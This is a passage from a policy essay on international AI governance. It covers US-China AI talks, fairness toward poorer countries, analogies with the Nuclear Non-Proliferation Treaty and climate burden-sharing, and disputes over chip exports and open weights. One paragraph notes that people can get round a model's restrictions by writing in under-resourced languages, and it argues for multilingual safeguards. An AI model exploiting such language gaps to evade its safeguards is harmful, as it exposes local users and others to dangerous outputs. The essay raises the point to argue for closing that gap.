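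A slowdown could also benefit poor countries by giving call-centre workers more time to find other jobs. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, partly because economists have studied AI mainly in rich countries.

The United States and China could do most of the slowing by themselves, since they hold 90 percent of the compute in the largest known AI clusters. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an American analyst who considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. *Xi meets Trump, calling for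 continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI to remain "always" under human control. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Adan accepts that there are good reasons to start with a small group, since a few countries host the companies that create most of the risk and can agree faster among themselves. But she thinks such agreements eventually fail unless others join, because capabilities spread, and a single country that let someone publish software for designing biological weapons could endanger everyone. She cites two treaties, one on investment and one on counterfeit goods, that collapsed after rich countries negotiated them largely without the South. She also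 warned in 2023 that countries left out would distrust rules against spreading a technology if those rules seemed to hold back their development. Indonesia's reaction to the chip rule suggests that she was right.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who want a treaty on advanced AI often point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons. All other members promise never to get any and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

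Critics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty usually object that its duties are unequal. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections at once, while countries with them promised to pursue disarmament but set no deadline. India never signed, and after its 1998 nuclear tests Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". An AI treaty would repeat this inequality if it let today's leading companies keep their models and stopped everyone else from building similar ones. The US diffusion rule came fairly close, but it was not a treaty, so the countries in its middle tier had never agreed to it.

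Defenders of limits on frontier AI reply that these would fall on a few rich developers and spare poor countries. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, Google and OpenAI would have to stop any runs above the cap, while Malawi would not have to change its plans. The duties would still be unequal, but this time the powerful would carry most of them.

This reply is good if the cap binds the leaders, but it fits the November chip rule poorly, since that rule exempts American companies. The reply also becomes weaker over time, because a country that is spared today may want to train a large model in ten years and be stopped by the rule just as it catches up. Applying the same cap to everyone would help, but OpenAI would still own the models it trained before the cap. A fair treaty would probably have to restrict the use of those models too, or share their benefits, and set a date for reconsidering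 the cap.

Limits on AI would also be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can usually tell a uranium enrichment plant from a hospital, but the same data centre can train a dangerous model one month and process hospital records the next. AI inspectors would therefore need to see much more of a country's ordinary business, and governments that remember foreign officials running their affairs may not want them to. But countries without nuclear weapons benefited from the nuclear treaty, because it made their neighbours less likely to build bombs. A limit on AI that worked would likewise protect people in countries with no AI industry.

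### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate law divides duties another way. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All countries share the responsibility because they all contribute to the problem and suffer from it, but rich countries have a larger share because they caused more of the damage and can afford to do more about it. The philosopher Henry Shue defended this principle in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), arguing that a party that has gained by placing burdens on others without their consent should carry extra burdens until it has made up for the advantage.

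The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 put the idea into practice by setting binding emission targets only for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, largely because China and India had no targets, and within ten years China had become the largest emitter. Under the Paris Agreement, every country makes a pledge but decides for itself what to pledge.

For AI, the principle would put the heaviest duties on countries whose companies train frontier models. They would be the first to accept inspections and slow down, and they would pay for testing laboratories in other countries. The Southern civil society networks in Geneva wanted something like this. To avoid the trouble over Kyoto, negotiators could assign duties by how much compute a country has, not by whether the UN calls it developing. China would then be in the group with the heaviest duties.

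The analogy fails in one respect. Emissions add up, so a small country does little harm by cutting its share late. But a dangerous model can do damage from anywhere, and one leak may be enough. A country could reasonably get more time and money to build a regulator, but not permission to host a company that publishes instructions for making a pathogen. It therefore makes more sense to vary countries' shares of the costs of safety than to vary the minimum security rules. If every country has to meet those rules, the case for rich countries paying for them is stronger.

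### Where the two agendas agree and conflict

Several measures would help both people who fear a catastrophe and people who want to end present harms. At the Brookings webinar, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended tests that draw on Southeast Asian expertise, and safeguards that work in the region's languages. People can sometimes get round a model's restrictions by writing in a language its developers neglected, so these safeguards would protect local users and close a gap that a terrorist could use. He also wanted AI companies and Western governments to share defensive tools and computing credits, because scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia already employ hundreds of thousands of people and could use AI to cheat more victims.

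A public register of large data centres would be just as useful to both sides. An inspector could use it to find sites that could host a big training run, and a resident of Cerrillos could use it to find out how much groundwater a new data centre nearby would draw. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

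| Measure | Effect on catastrophic risk | Effect in poorer countries | Do the agendas agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and safeguards in more languages | Harder to get round restrictions | Fewer dangerous mistakes | Yes |
| Public register of data centres | Easier to find large training runs | Residents can see power and water use | Yes |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Researchers can report unsafe models | Annotators can report bad conditions | Yes |
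| Shared cyber defences | Critical systems are harder to attack | Fewer scams and outages | Yes |
| Cap on the largest training runs | More time for safety research | Some benefits and some job losses come later | Partly |
| Limits on chip exports | Fewer places can train dangerous models | Local developers depend more on foreign firms | Mostly not |
| Limits on open weights | Dangerous models are easier to recall | Less local control and adaptation | Mostly not |

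The conflict over open weights is hard to avoid. Anthony and colleagues report that developers in India had built at least six language models for local languages by 2024, and that open software helps countries escape contracts that tie them to one foreign supplier. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, the Nairobi group that advocates preparing for catastrophe, said at the Brookings webinar that open access also helps safety because more people can examine a model. She worried that rich countries would withhold information about advanced models in the name of national security, and that African researchers would lose out.

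A compromise would keep most models open and restrict only those that fail tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a pathogen. That would leave the Indian language models open. Developers could give approved researchers in Nairobi or São Paulo access to the restricted models through a secure connection. But a developer could end that access at any time unless a treaty or contract prevented it.
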